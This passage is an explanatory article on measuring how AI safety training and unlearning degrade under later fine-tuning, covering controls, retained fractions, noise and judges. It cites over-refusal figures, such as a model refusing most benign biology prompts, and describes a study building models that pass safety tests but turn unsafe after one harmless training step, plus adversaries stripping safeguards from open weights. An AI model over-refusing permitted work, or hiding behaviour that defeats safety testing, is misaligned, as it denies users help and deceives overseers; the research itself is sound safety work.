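# Initial Effect and Persistence in Measuring How AI Safety Interventions Degrade

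## Safety interventions and the later training that can undo them

A language model trained for safety and then trained further on other data sometimes answers dangerous requests about as readily as a model that never had safety training. Either the safety training was weak from the start and needs to be improved, or its effect was strong but wore off and needs to be protected during the later training or restored afterwards.

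### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

Nearly everything a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. At each step of training, an algorithm compares the model's output on a batch of examples with the output the trainers want, then adjusts each weight slightly to narrow the gap. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can follow how a behaviour changes during training by loading and testing a series of checkpoints.

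Pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage of training, uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as a company's customer-service conversations. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices containing far fewer numbers than W. The addition can change W in only a few independent directions, which might help preserve safety behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA softened the early collapse of refusals when they fine-tuned models on harmless data, but protected less as the fine-tuning grew in scale.

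### Refusal training, unlearning and alignment fine-tuning

An intervention is training intended to make a model safer. The most common one is refusal training. Developers train the model to imitate example refusals of harmful requests, or they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers train it to favour the kind they prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Refusal training changes how the model responds but is not designed to remove what it knows, so a user who gets around the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) may still get the full answer.

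Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method, CUT, that trains the model to minimise the sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both penalties depend on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text. L_forget is small when the activations on hazardous text resemble those of a model with only a novice's knowledge of the subject. L_retain is small when the activations on ordinary text stay close to those of the original model, and α sets the balance between the two penalties. If the method works, a jailbreak gains an attacker little, because the model can't give useful hazardous answers even when it doesn't refuse. Later training is one way to test whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach.

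Alignment fine-tuning is a broad category of safety intervention. A pre-trained model continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone, so developers fine-tune it to follow instructions, be truthful and avoid harm. This training usually also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. These behaviors can degrade by different amounts. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded at high rates while general usefulness declined only mildly.

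### How researchers score an intervention

For refusals the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a harmful behaviour y and N test prompts, as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to prompt xᵢ, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Their benchmark, HarmBench, contains 510 such behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, ranging from cybercrime to misinformation. It also fixes the length of the replies, since they found that length alone could shift the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring rules.

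The classifier c, or "judge", matters as much as the prompts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight published judges on 1,040 replies to a single attack from two of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One judge flagged 34 replies that the human had passed, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Tracking a model through later training therefore requires using the same judge throughout. Even then, a judge that reacts to style may err more at one checkpoint than at another, because later training also changes a model's writing style.

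A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also count over-refusals. *XSTest* (2023) defines these as refusals of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and *OR-Bench* (2024) supplies 80,000 such requests as test prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a check. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that a Llama model declined to help with a website for debatable content that focused on freedom of speech. Newer models also over-refuse. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on twelve benign biology research prompts, each tried five times.

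Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The Indian model Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. A fall in refusals after later training is therefore ambiguous until someone checks which refusals disappeared, since some may have been refusals of harmless prompts.

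The standard test of whether unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Li and colleagues used the unlearning method CUT to lower the score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on introductory virology questions fell much more, so CUT had also removed some knowledge that it should have kept.

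Low accuracy on WMDP does not prove that a model has unlearned weapons knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found cases in which the score did not reflect whether a model had unlearned a category of this knowledge, and "unlearned" information was often easy to recover.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. Its benchmark consists of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers teach a model about all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20, whose questions and answers form the forget set. Because the authors exist nowhere else, the researchers can easily build a never-trained control, a comparison model that never saw the forget set. For each question they compute a truth ratio, the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers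 divided by the probability it gives to a rephrased right answer. They then use a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the control's. None of the four unlearning methods they tried came close to matching the control.

### Initial effect, retained fraction and persistence

A score describes a model. To get at the effect of an intervention, researchers need an untreated control: the same model without the intervention, which then goes through the same later training. Later training means any training that comes after the intervention, whatever its purpose. With attack success rate as the score, the effect after t steps of later training is

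E(t) = (attack success rate of the control at step t) − (attack success rate of the treated model at step t)

The initial effect, E(0), is the difference before any later training. The retained fraction is E(t) divided by E(0). The same definitions apply to unlearning, with WMDP accuracy in place of attack success. For example, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, an initial effect of 36.2 percentage points.

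In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations, with or without added safety examples. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca, a harmless collection of general instructions and answers, and measured the share of each model's answers that were harmful before and after this second round of training.

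| Model | Harmful answers before Alpaca | Harmful answers after Alpaca | Initial effect | Effect after Alpaca | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated control | 63.33% | 55.33% | | | |
| About 7,700 safety examples | 3.33% | 32.33% | 60.0 points | 23.0 points | 38% |
| 1,000 random safety examples | 21.67% | 56.33% | 41.7 points | −1.0 point | about zero |

The 1,000 safety examples made the last model much less harmful, but fine-tuning on Alpaca erased that effect. Someone who tested the model only after Alpaca would wrongly conclude that the examples had done nothing. The control is needed to interpret the other row too. The model with 7,700 examples became 29 points more harmful, but its advantage over the control shrank by 37 points because the control became less harmful during the same fine-tuning.

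Persistence is how well the effect survives later training, and it depends on the whole course of E(t). If 38% of the effect remains at the end, the rest may have disappeared in the first few steps or gradually. To see which, researchers need a trajectory, a series of measurements of one model at successive checkpoints. They also need several training runs, each of which repeats the intervention and the later training with a different random seed (the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples). When Qi, Wei and colleagues reran published tests of two safeguards, changing only the seeds for the later training was enough to make both safeguards fail.

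### Where later training comes from

Customers are behind much of this later training. In January 2024, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced it. When the model is closed, the customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on it, and the customer uses the result without seeing the weights. Henderson and colleagues imagine a firm that customises a model for a school app and removes its safeguards without noticing. Such a firm has no particular reason to test for harmful answers, since nothing in its own data was harmful.

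Developers also train their own models further, to add skills or patch newly discovered jailbreaks, and each round can undo earlier safety work. Outsiders seldom see the intermediate checkpoints, but they can compare one released generation with the next. Al Hasan and Biswas found that harmful compliance on one benchmark stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. This is reassuring about Meta's safety practices, but it provides little evidence about whether safety training persists, because each generation received its own.

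Safeguards can also be removed deliberately. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters, monitoring and access controls. Almost the only safeguards left are those in the weights, and an adversary can remove them with further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more difficulty. They distinguish the average user who damages a safeguard by accident from the adversary who does so on purpose. The typical value of E(t) over many runs is informative about accidental damage, but the lowest value that any feasible training could reach is what matters against an adversary.

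### The 2023 finding

Research on accidental loss largely starts with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share rated 5, which is a strict cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to one set of ratings on the same scale and found a success rate of 1.3% when they counted only 5s and 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or higher.

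Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, from 1.8% to 88.8%. More surprisingly, one pass through Alpaca, a harmless dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier alignment or that training for helpfulness might pull against harmlessness, but they did not decide between the two explanations.

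They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, as most studies since have done, and had no untreated control. Their figures show that refusals weakened. Calculating how much of the safety training's effect survived would also require knowing how often a model without that training would have answered harmfully. Suppose that such a Llama model would have answered 60% of the prompts harmfully, both before and after Alpaca. Then the 16.1% means that the safety training in Llama-2-7b-Chat kept about 74% of its initial effect. If the untreated rate were only 20% at both points, it kept about a fifth.

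## Why one measurement after later training is not enough

Even with an untreated control, researchers who test only after later training can't tell whether a small E(t) reflects a weak initial effect that mostly persisted or a strong one that mostly faded.

### One number for two unknowns

It follows from the definition of the retained fraction, R(t), that

E(t) = E(0) × R(t)

A study that tests only at step t can estimate E(t), the left-hand side of the equation, but neither factor on the right. In statistical terms, the two factors are not identified, because many pairs of values would fit any amount of such data equally well. More test prompts or training runs would make the estimate of E(t) more precise but would not help separate the factors.

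Take two hypothetical interventions, A and B, on a model that answers 60% of harmful prompts throughout if it receives neither.

| | Untreated control | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before later training | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Initial effect | | 50 points | 20 points |
| Attack success rate after 100 steps | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Effect after 100 steps | | 15 points | 15 points |
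| Retained fraction | | 30% | 75% |

Someone who tests only after 100 steps will find that the two are equally good. In fact A began as a strong intervention and lost most of its effect, while B was weak from the start and lost little. (The fractions are in percentage points, and another scale could give different ones.)

If later training can only shrink an effect, the single measurement implies that the initial effect was at least 15 points. It was at most 60, because the attack success rate can't fall below zero. The retained fraction is therefore between 25% and 100%, a range too wide to be very useful. Even the lower limit of 15 points is uncertain, because later training sometimes makes a model safer. If it helps the treated model more than the control, the effect grows. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a 2026 paper, reports such a safety improvement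 in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been fairly harmful to begin with.

Published results can be just as ambiguous if the reader looks only at measurements taken after later training. *LoX* (2025), a paper on making safety training resist fine-tuning, compares models that received different amounts of safety training and were then trained to solve mathematics problems. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was 33% for the model with the fewest safety examples (22,500) and 15% for the one with the most (65,600). The extra examples might have produced a stronger initial effect, a more durable one, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the attack success rates from before the mathematics training, which *LoX* also measured.

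### The ranking depends on the step

A and B are level at step 100 only because their curves happen to cross there. To see what happens at other steps, suppose that each effect decays exponentially, losing the same proportion of what remains at every step:

E(t) = E(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of steps in which the effect halves. Solving for h gives

h = t × ln 2 / ln(E(0)/E(t))

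The half-life of A is 100 × 0.693 / ln(50/15), or about 58 steps. The half-life of B is 100 × 0.693 / ln(20/15), or about 241 steps. We can then use the half-lives to calculate the effect at any other step.

| Steps of later training | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 27.4 points | 17.3 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 4.5 points | 11.3 points |
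| 300 | 1.4 points | 8.4 points |

Researchers who stop at step 50 will recommend A, which leads by ten points, while those who stop at step 300 will recommend B, whose effect is by then about six times as large as A's. Both measurements are correct, but the recommendations differ because of the stopping point, which researchers often choose for convenience. A score that summarises the whole trajectory depends less on any one step, though it requires other choices.

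Safety measurements of real models are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Measured safety varied with the random seed, often substantially, and the size of this variation depended on the number of passes through the data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, two Qwen models fluctuated widely in harmfulness when fine-tuned on either of two question-answering datasets. A single checkpoint from such a run could easily have unusually high or low harmfulness.

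### Strengthening or protecting

A developer who finds an attack success rate of 45% after later training could strengthen the intervention with more or better safety examples. Or they could protect it by mixing safety examples into the later training or repeating the safety training afterwards.

Because E(0) and R(t) multiply, doubling either would double the remaining effect, so which one to improve depends on which has more room to grow. A's initial effect is already 50 points out of a possible 60. Raising it to 60, with the retained fraction still at 30%, would leave only 18 points after 100 steps, a gain of 3. Protection that doubled the retained fraction to 60% would leave 30 points.

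B would gain more from a larger initial effect than from protection. Perfect protection would keep all 20 of its initial points, a gain of 5, whereas doubling the initial effect to 40 points would leave 30, a gain of 15, if the retained fraction stayed at 75%. So a developer who mistakes A for a weak intervention will spend the budget on stronger refusal training and gain almost nothing, and one who mistakes B for a fragile intervention will waste effort on protection. These calculations assume that changing one factor doesn't affect the other, which might be false because a stronger intervention could also fade faster.

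Vaccine researchers have the same problem when a vaccinated person falls ill. In primary vaccine failure, the person never developed immunity. In secondary failure, immunity developed and then waned. According to *Mumps Outbreaks in Vaccinated Populations*, current tests for mumps immunity can't distinguish the two unless they are done at the right times. The distinction affects the remedy. *Measles and Rubella Diagnostic and Classification Challenges in Near- and Post-Elimination Countries* reports that about 2–7% of children vaccinated at 12 months don't respond to the measles component, and that almost all of them are expected to respond to a second dose. About another 5% of vaccinated children lose protective antibody levels after 10–15 years, and an early second dose is less clearly a remedy for that.

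A drop in the calculated efficacy of rotavirus vaccines does not by itself justify a booster. Calculated efficacy can be as much as 40% lower in a child's second year than in the first, but *Does Anybody Want an Injectable Rotavirus Vaccine, and Why?* points out that nobody knows the course of the waning, because researchers usually calculate efficacy at only a few fixed times, such as one year and two years. The paper favours a focus on vaccinating infants instead.

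### Measuring only before later training

The opposite error is to test a model once, before any later training, and assume that the result will last. At step 0, A looks two and a half times as strong as B, and the scores give no sign that B will be ahead by step 300. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning the model can reveal such a change in advance with certainty.

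They begin with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned in the static sense if it gives none of these answers. The later training is a single step on a dataset V:

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the model's error on V, and α for the size of the step. A model is robust if it still gives none of the forbidden answers after this step, whatever the value of α. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so this is a minimal requirement.

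According to their first theorem, static alignment doesn't guarantee robustness for any choice of O and V, even if V is entirely harmless. For any robust model, they can construct a second one that gives the same output for every possible input but produces a forbidden answer after one step. Before that step, no number of questions is enough to tell the two models apart by their answers alone.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input x by two weights, w₁ and w₂, outputs x whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 0.1 and 10. Suppose each version is trained for one step, with α = 0.01 and squared error, towards an output of 2 for the input 1. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so the small weight in the second version gets a large update. The first version's weights become 1.01 and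 1.01, and its output rises from 1 to 1.02. The second version's weights become 0.2 and 10.001, and its output rises from 1 to 2.0002.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They take the last two layers of a network, W₁ and W₂, and replace them with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A, where A is an invertible matrix. When the layers multiply, A cancels and the output is unchanged. After one training step, however, the output for a forbidden question x₀ is

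f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − α[(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ + x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀] + k

where S = AAᵀ, x̄ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by the model's errors on them, and k doesn't depend on A. The matrix S affects only the change that training produces, so it is invisible beforehand. The researchers show that a suitable S can make f⁺(x₀) equal any number, including the one that represents the forbidden answer.

Their second theorem shows that if there are h hidden units between the two layers, one step can bring out as many as h − 1 forbidden answers at once. The amount of misbehaviour that a model can hide can therefore grow without limit as the network gets wider.

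The formal proof covers a simplified case in which the last two layers are linear and produce a single number, training minimises squared error, and the step changes only those two layers. The researchers say the argument extends to many other measures of error. The model must also make some error on V, and x̄ and x₀ must not be at right angles to each other or point in the same direction after passing through W₁. These conditions usually hold. More importantly, A depends on V, the step size and the forbidden question. For each planned update there is some model that the update would ruin, but the theorem doesn't provide one model that every update would ruin. Nor does it show that ordinary training would ever produce such a model.

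To test whether real language models can be this fragile, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before further training but badly after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca. They then gave the original and fragile versions that same single step and compared their answers to harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. Another model, Llama Guard, judged which answers were unsafe.

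| Model | Unsafe answers before the step | Unsafe answers after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 4.6% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 14.8% | 19.1% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 5.2% | 95.6% |

Anyone who chose between the two Mistral models by their scores before the step would have picked the fragile one. The researchers found the same pattern with unlearning. On TOFU's questions about fictitious authors, both fragile models' scores on the forget set rose from 0 to 1, so all of the apparently unlearned information came back. The researchers also trained the models to become dishonest, and the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2%.

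Some other harmless data also made the fragile Llama unsafe. A step on different Alpaca examples raised its unsafe answers to 90.6%, a step on Dolly to 77.7%, and a step on mathematics problems to only 7.7%. Mathematics did trigger unsafe answers in a version of the model that the researchers had trained and tested with steps ten times as large. With steps a tenth of the original size, the researchers couldn't produce a model that was safe before the step and unsafe after it.

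Bakman and colleagues show that such fragility is possible, but they don't claim that it commonly arises in normal training. Their original models suggest that it doesn't, at least after a single step. The fragile models also did not match the originals exactly, so broader testing might have exposed them. The researchers reply that someone could add the questions from any fixed benchmark to the training to ensure that the model passes it.

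How much the proof matters in practice depends on where the model came from. If developers know how they trained a model, and similar models have kept their safety behaviour through similar later training, a good initial score is reasonable evidence that this one will too. If the weights were downloaded from a stranger, someone may have deliberately made the safety behaviour fragile. In both cases, the proof shows that questioning the model is not enough to be certain that its safety behaviour will survive later training. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, how training will update them, or the model's behaviour after an update.

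### What a second measurement adds

Testing both the treated model and the control before and after later training is enough to distinguish A from B and to choose the more promising remedy for each.

If researchers repeat the procedure over several training runs, two measurements per run also give a fair estimate of the average loss, but they are much less informative about individual runs. Parsons and McCormick (2024), in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, simulated people whose scores changed at known rates and added enough noise to account for half the variance in each measurement. With two measurements per person, they recovered the average rate without bias, but their estimates of individual rates correlated with the true ones at only 0.41. A third measurement raised this to 0.57. Increasing the sample from 200 people to 2,000 did not appreciably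 change the typical correlation. If training runs are similarly noisy, two checkpoints per run will not reliably show which runs lose safety fastest, however many runs there are.

Two measurements also leave the shape of the curve unknown. The half-lives of 58 and 241 steps came from assuming exponential decay, which two measurements can't test because an exponential curve passes through any two positive, declining values. Exponential decay is steepest at the start, but there is some reason to expect the steepest losses to come later.

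Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions in which the weights can move. A shift of size d in these directions does damage proportional to d². Fine-tuning on an unrelated task at first moves the weights almost at right angles to these directions. Under the conditions they assume, the path then gradually bends towards them, and d grows in proportion to t², where t is training time. The damage therefore grows in proportion to t⁴, so it is very small at first but soon becomes large. Their derivation holds only early in training, and it measures damage by the probability of ideal answers, not by attack success.

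Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a curve of roughly this kind in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and used a separate model to score its safety during training. The score fell from about 5 to 4 early on, while the weights were changing fastest, and then to below 1 as the changes slowed.

The choice of shape makes a large difference to the forecast. Each of these three curves for intervention A starts at 50 points and passes through 15 points at step 100:

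| Assumed shape | Effect at step 50 | Effect at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 27.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Loss proportional to t⁴ | 47.8 points | None (it reaches zero at about step 109) |
| Quick drop, then a plateau | 15 points | 15 points |

The effect may even change direction as training continues. When Bakman and colleagues kept training their fragile Llama on Alpaca, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.6% to 91.5% after one step and 97.7% after two, then fell to 81.5% by step 200. Measuring only at steps 0 and 200 would not have shown how quickly the rate rose or that it later partly recovered.

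Also testing A at step 50 would distinguish the three curves in the table, unless the measurements were very noisy. It would be weaker evidence about step 300, since curves that agree up to step 100 can still diverge later.

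## Establishing the initial effect

A retained fraction is the remaining effect divided by the initial effect, so an error in measuring the initial effect makes the retained fraction wrong too. If researchers measure intervention A's initial effect as 40 points when it is really 50, they will calculate that the 15 points left after 100 steps are 38% of the original effect instead of 30%.

### The steps of the measurement

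The measurement starts with an untreated control. Ideally, researchers copy the model just before the intervention, then train one copy with safety examples and the other without them. Hsiung and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B. A raw pre-trained model is a poor control for a finished chat model. It may respond to a harmful request with a rambling continuation of the text, which a judge may score as harmless even though the model has had no safety training.

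Both models then answer the same harmful prompts, and the same judge scores the answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two judges sort the same 35,005 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Llama 3.1 70B classified 5.6% as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 8.3%. If one judge scored the control and the other scored the treated model, the estimated effect would include the difference between the judges.

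Each model should also answer each prompt several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. The verdict changed at least once on 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict on five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

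Some verdicts changed even at temperature 0. Graphics processors don't always repeat a calculation exactly, and the judge, Claude, was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the prompts, and Claude still gave mixed verdicts on 9 of these.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove randomness, unless researchers want to study the model at that temperature, because changing the temperature changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. It is safer to average several answers sampled at the temperature users will have.

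The last step is to repeat the intervention with several random seeds and average the treated models' rates before subtracting them from the control's.

### The control needs the later training too

In the earlier example, the control answered 60% of harmful prompts throughout. Suppose instead that the later training raises its rate to 70%:

| | Before later training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
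| Untreated control | 60% | 70% |
| Intervention A | 10% | 45% |
| Effect | 50 points | 25 points |

Someone who measured the control only at the start would subtract 45 from 60 and report a remaining effect of 15 points and a retained fraction of 30%. The correct figures are 25 points and 50%. The control had no safety intervention to lose, so its 10-point rise must have another cause. For example, the later training might have made the model better at following all kinds of instructions.

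The control can also move the other way, as it did when Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on Alpaca. The direction depends on the data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model wrote itself. The self-written answers reduced safety much less, and after one pass through Dolly with them, the model was safer than before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini also became less harmful on average when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, though OpenAI may have added safeguards during or after the training.

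It is therefore risky to take the control's movement from another study or to assume that it is zero. Training the control requires one extra run per seed, but the same control can serve every intervention that starts from the same model.

### How precise a measured rate is

Each answer scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the true rate is p, the variance of one score is p(1 − p). The measured rate is the average of n scores, and if these are independent its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as the square root of this:

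SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 60% on 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

| Attack success rate | Standard error with 100 prompts | Standard error with 240 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 40% | 4.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 60% | 4.9 points | 3.2 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. A rate of 60% therefore has an interval of about 50–70% with 100 prompts and 54–66% with 240.

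An effect is less certain than either of the rates behind it. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE(effect) = √(SE(control)² + SE(treated)²)

Intervention B lowered the rate from 60% to 40%. The standard error of this 20-point effect is 6.9 points with 100 prompts and 4.5 with 240, so the confidence intervals are 6–34 points and 11–29 points. Even if researchers used 240 prompts and knew that exactly 15 points remained after the later training, they could not tell whether B had lost half its effect or none of it, because dividing 15 by each end of the interval gives a retained fraction between 52% and 134%.

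Since both models answer the same prompts, researchers can get a more precise estimate with little extra work by subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and calculating the standard error of these differences. Miller recommends this paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation cancels. In the best case for B, the treated model complies only with prompts that the control also complies with. The difference is then 1 on 20% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, so the mean difference has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/n), which is 4.0 points for 100 prompts and 2.6 for 240.

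Sampling more answers to each prompt also makes the estimate more precise, up to a limit. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes error. Ten answers to each of 240 prompts do not count as 2,400 independent observations.

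The same caution applies to prompts that are variations on one request. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

### One training run is one observation

Thousands of answers from one treated model can be used to measure that model precisely, but they don't show how much the next training run would differ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns against "sacrificial pseudoreplication", which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from several. The unit for measuring an intervention's effect is the training run.

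Fraser and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning runs can differ. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized versions of Alpaca and Dolly, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints, and another 50 came from the experiment with self-written answers. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and measured the share that each model fulfilled.

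Llama models trained for four passes through Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, even though the data, settings and test prompts were the same. This nine-point gap is more than half of the 15 points that interventions A and B had left after 100 steps. It is the largest in the study, so a gap of this size should not be expected every time.

A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. A comparison between one treated run and one control run would then have a standard error of five or six points from seed variation alone. With five runs of each, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. A growth-curve model can estimate this variation between runs separately from the noise in each measurement.

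Temperature had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have concluded the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given a request to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a reprimand in one run and the insults in another. An evaluation may therefore need more repeats after later training than before it.

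### When little knowledge comes back

Studies of unlearning often retrain the model on some of the forgotten material and report how much accuracy returns. This result is easy to misread if the initial effect is unknown, as data from Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, show. They applied 12 unlearning methods to language models and examined how each changed the model's internals and its answers.

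Their main internal measure is the sensitivity of the weights. For each weight, they calculate how strongly the model's error on a text would respond to a small nudge in that weight, then square the result and average it over many texts on a subject:

Fᵢ = (1/N) · Σ (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²

where θᵢ is the weight, L(x) is the model's error on text x, and N is the number of texts. A list of these values for all the weights they track shows which parts of the model matter for the subject. They compare the lists from before and after unlearning:

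Shift = 100% × ‖F(before) − F(after)‖ / ‖F(before)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector formed by the list. The shift is calculated for hazardous text that the model should forget, related text that it should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. A large shift shows that the model has changed, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

On Llama-3.1-8B and the WMDP questions, three methods produced shifts below 1% on every kind of text, so they changed essentially nothing. Five active methods produced shifts of 6–8% on the hazardous text and hardly affected the general text, but most of them affected the related text at least as much as the hazardous text. The remaining four produced shifts of 11–22% on the general text, and the models' general knowledge collapsed.

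Ataee and Triantafillou then gave 11 of the 12 resulting checkpoints the same small amount of training on documents from the forget set. They measured the change in accuracy on the WMDP questions, averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity. For the three unchanged models, the change was between −0.2 and 0.6 points. The models from the active methods regained 5.9 to 30.2 points, and the three collapsed models regained 0 to 1.2.

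Treating low recovery as a sign of durable unlearning would rank the unchanged and collapsed models highest. The retained fractions can be calculated from the accuracies in the paper's appendix. Because the untreated model didn't go through relearning, the three unchanged models can serve as the control. The table compares their average with three active methods and with gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the hazardous text.

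| Method | General knowledge after unlearning | WMDP accuracy after unlearning | WMDP accuracy after relearning | Initial effect | Effect after relearning | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (three unchanged models) | 65.8% | 57.0% | 57.2% | | | |
| DPO | 64.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.3 points | −0.4 points | about zero |
| NPO | 62.9% | 40.3% | 56.2% | 16.7 points | 1.0 point | 6% |
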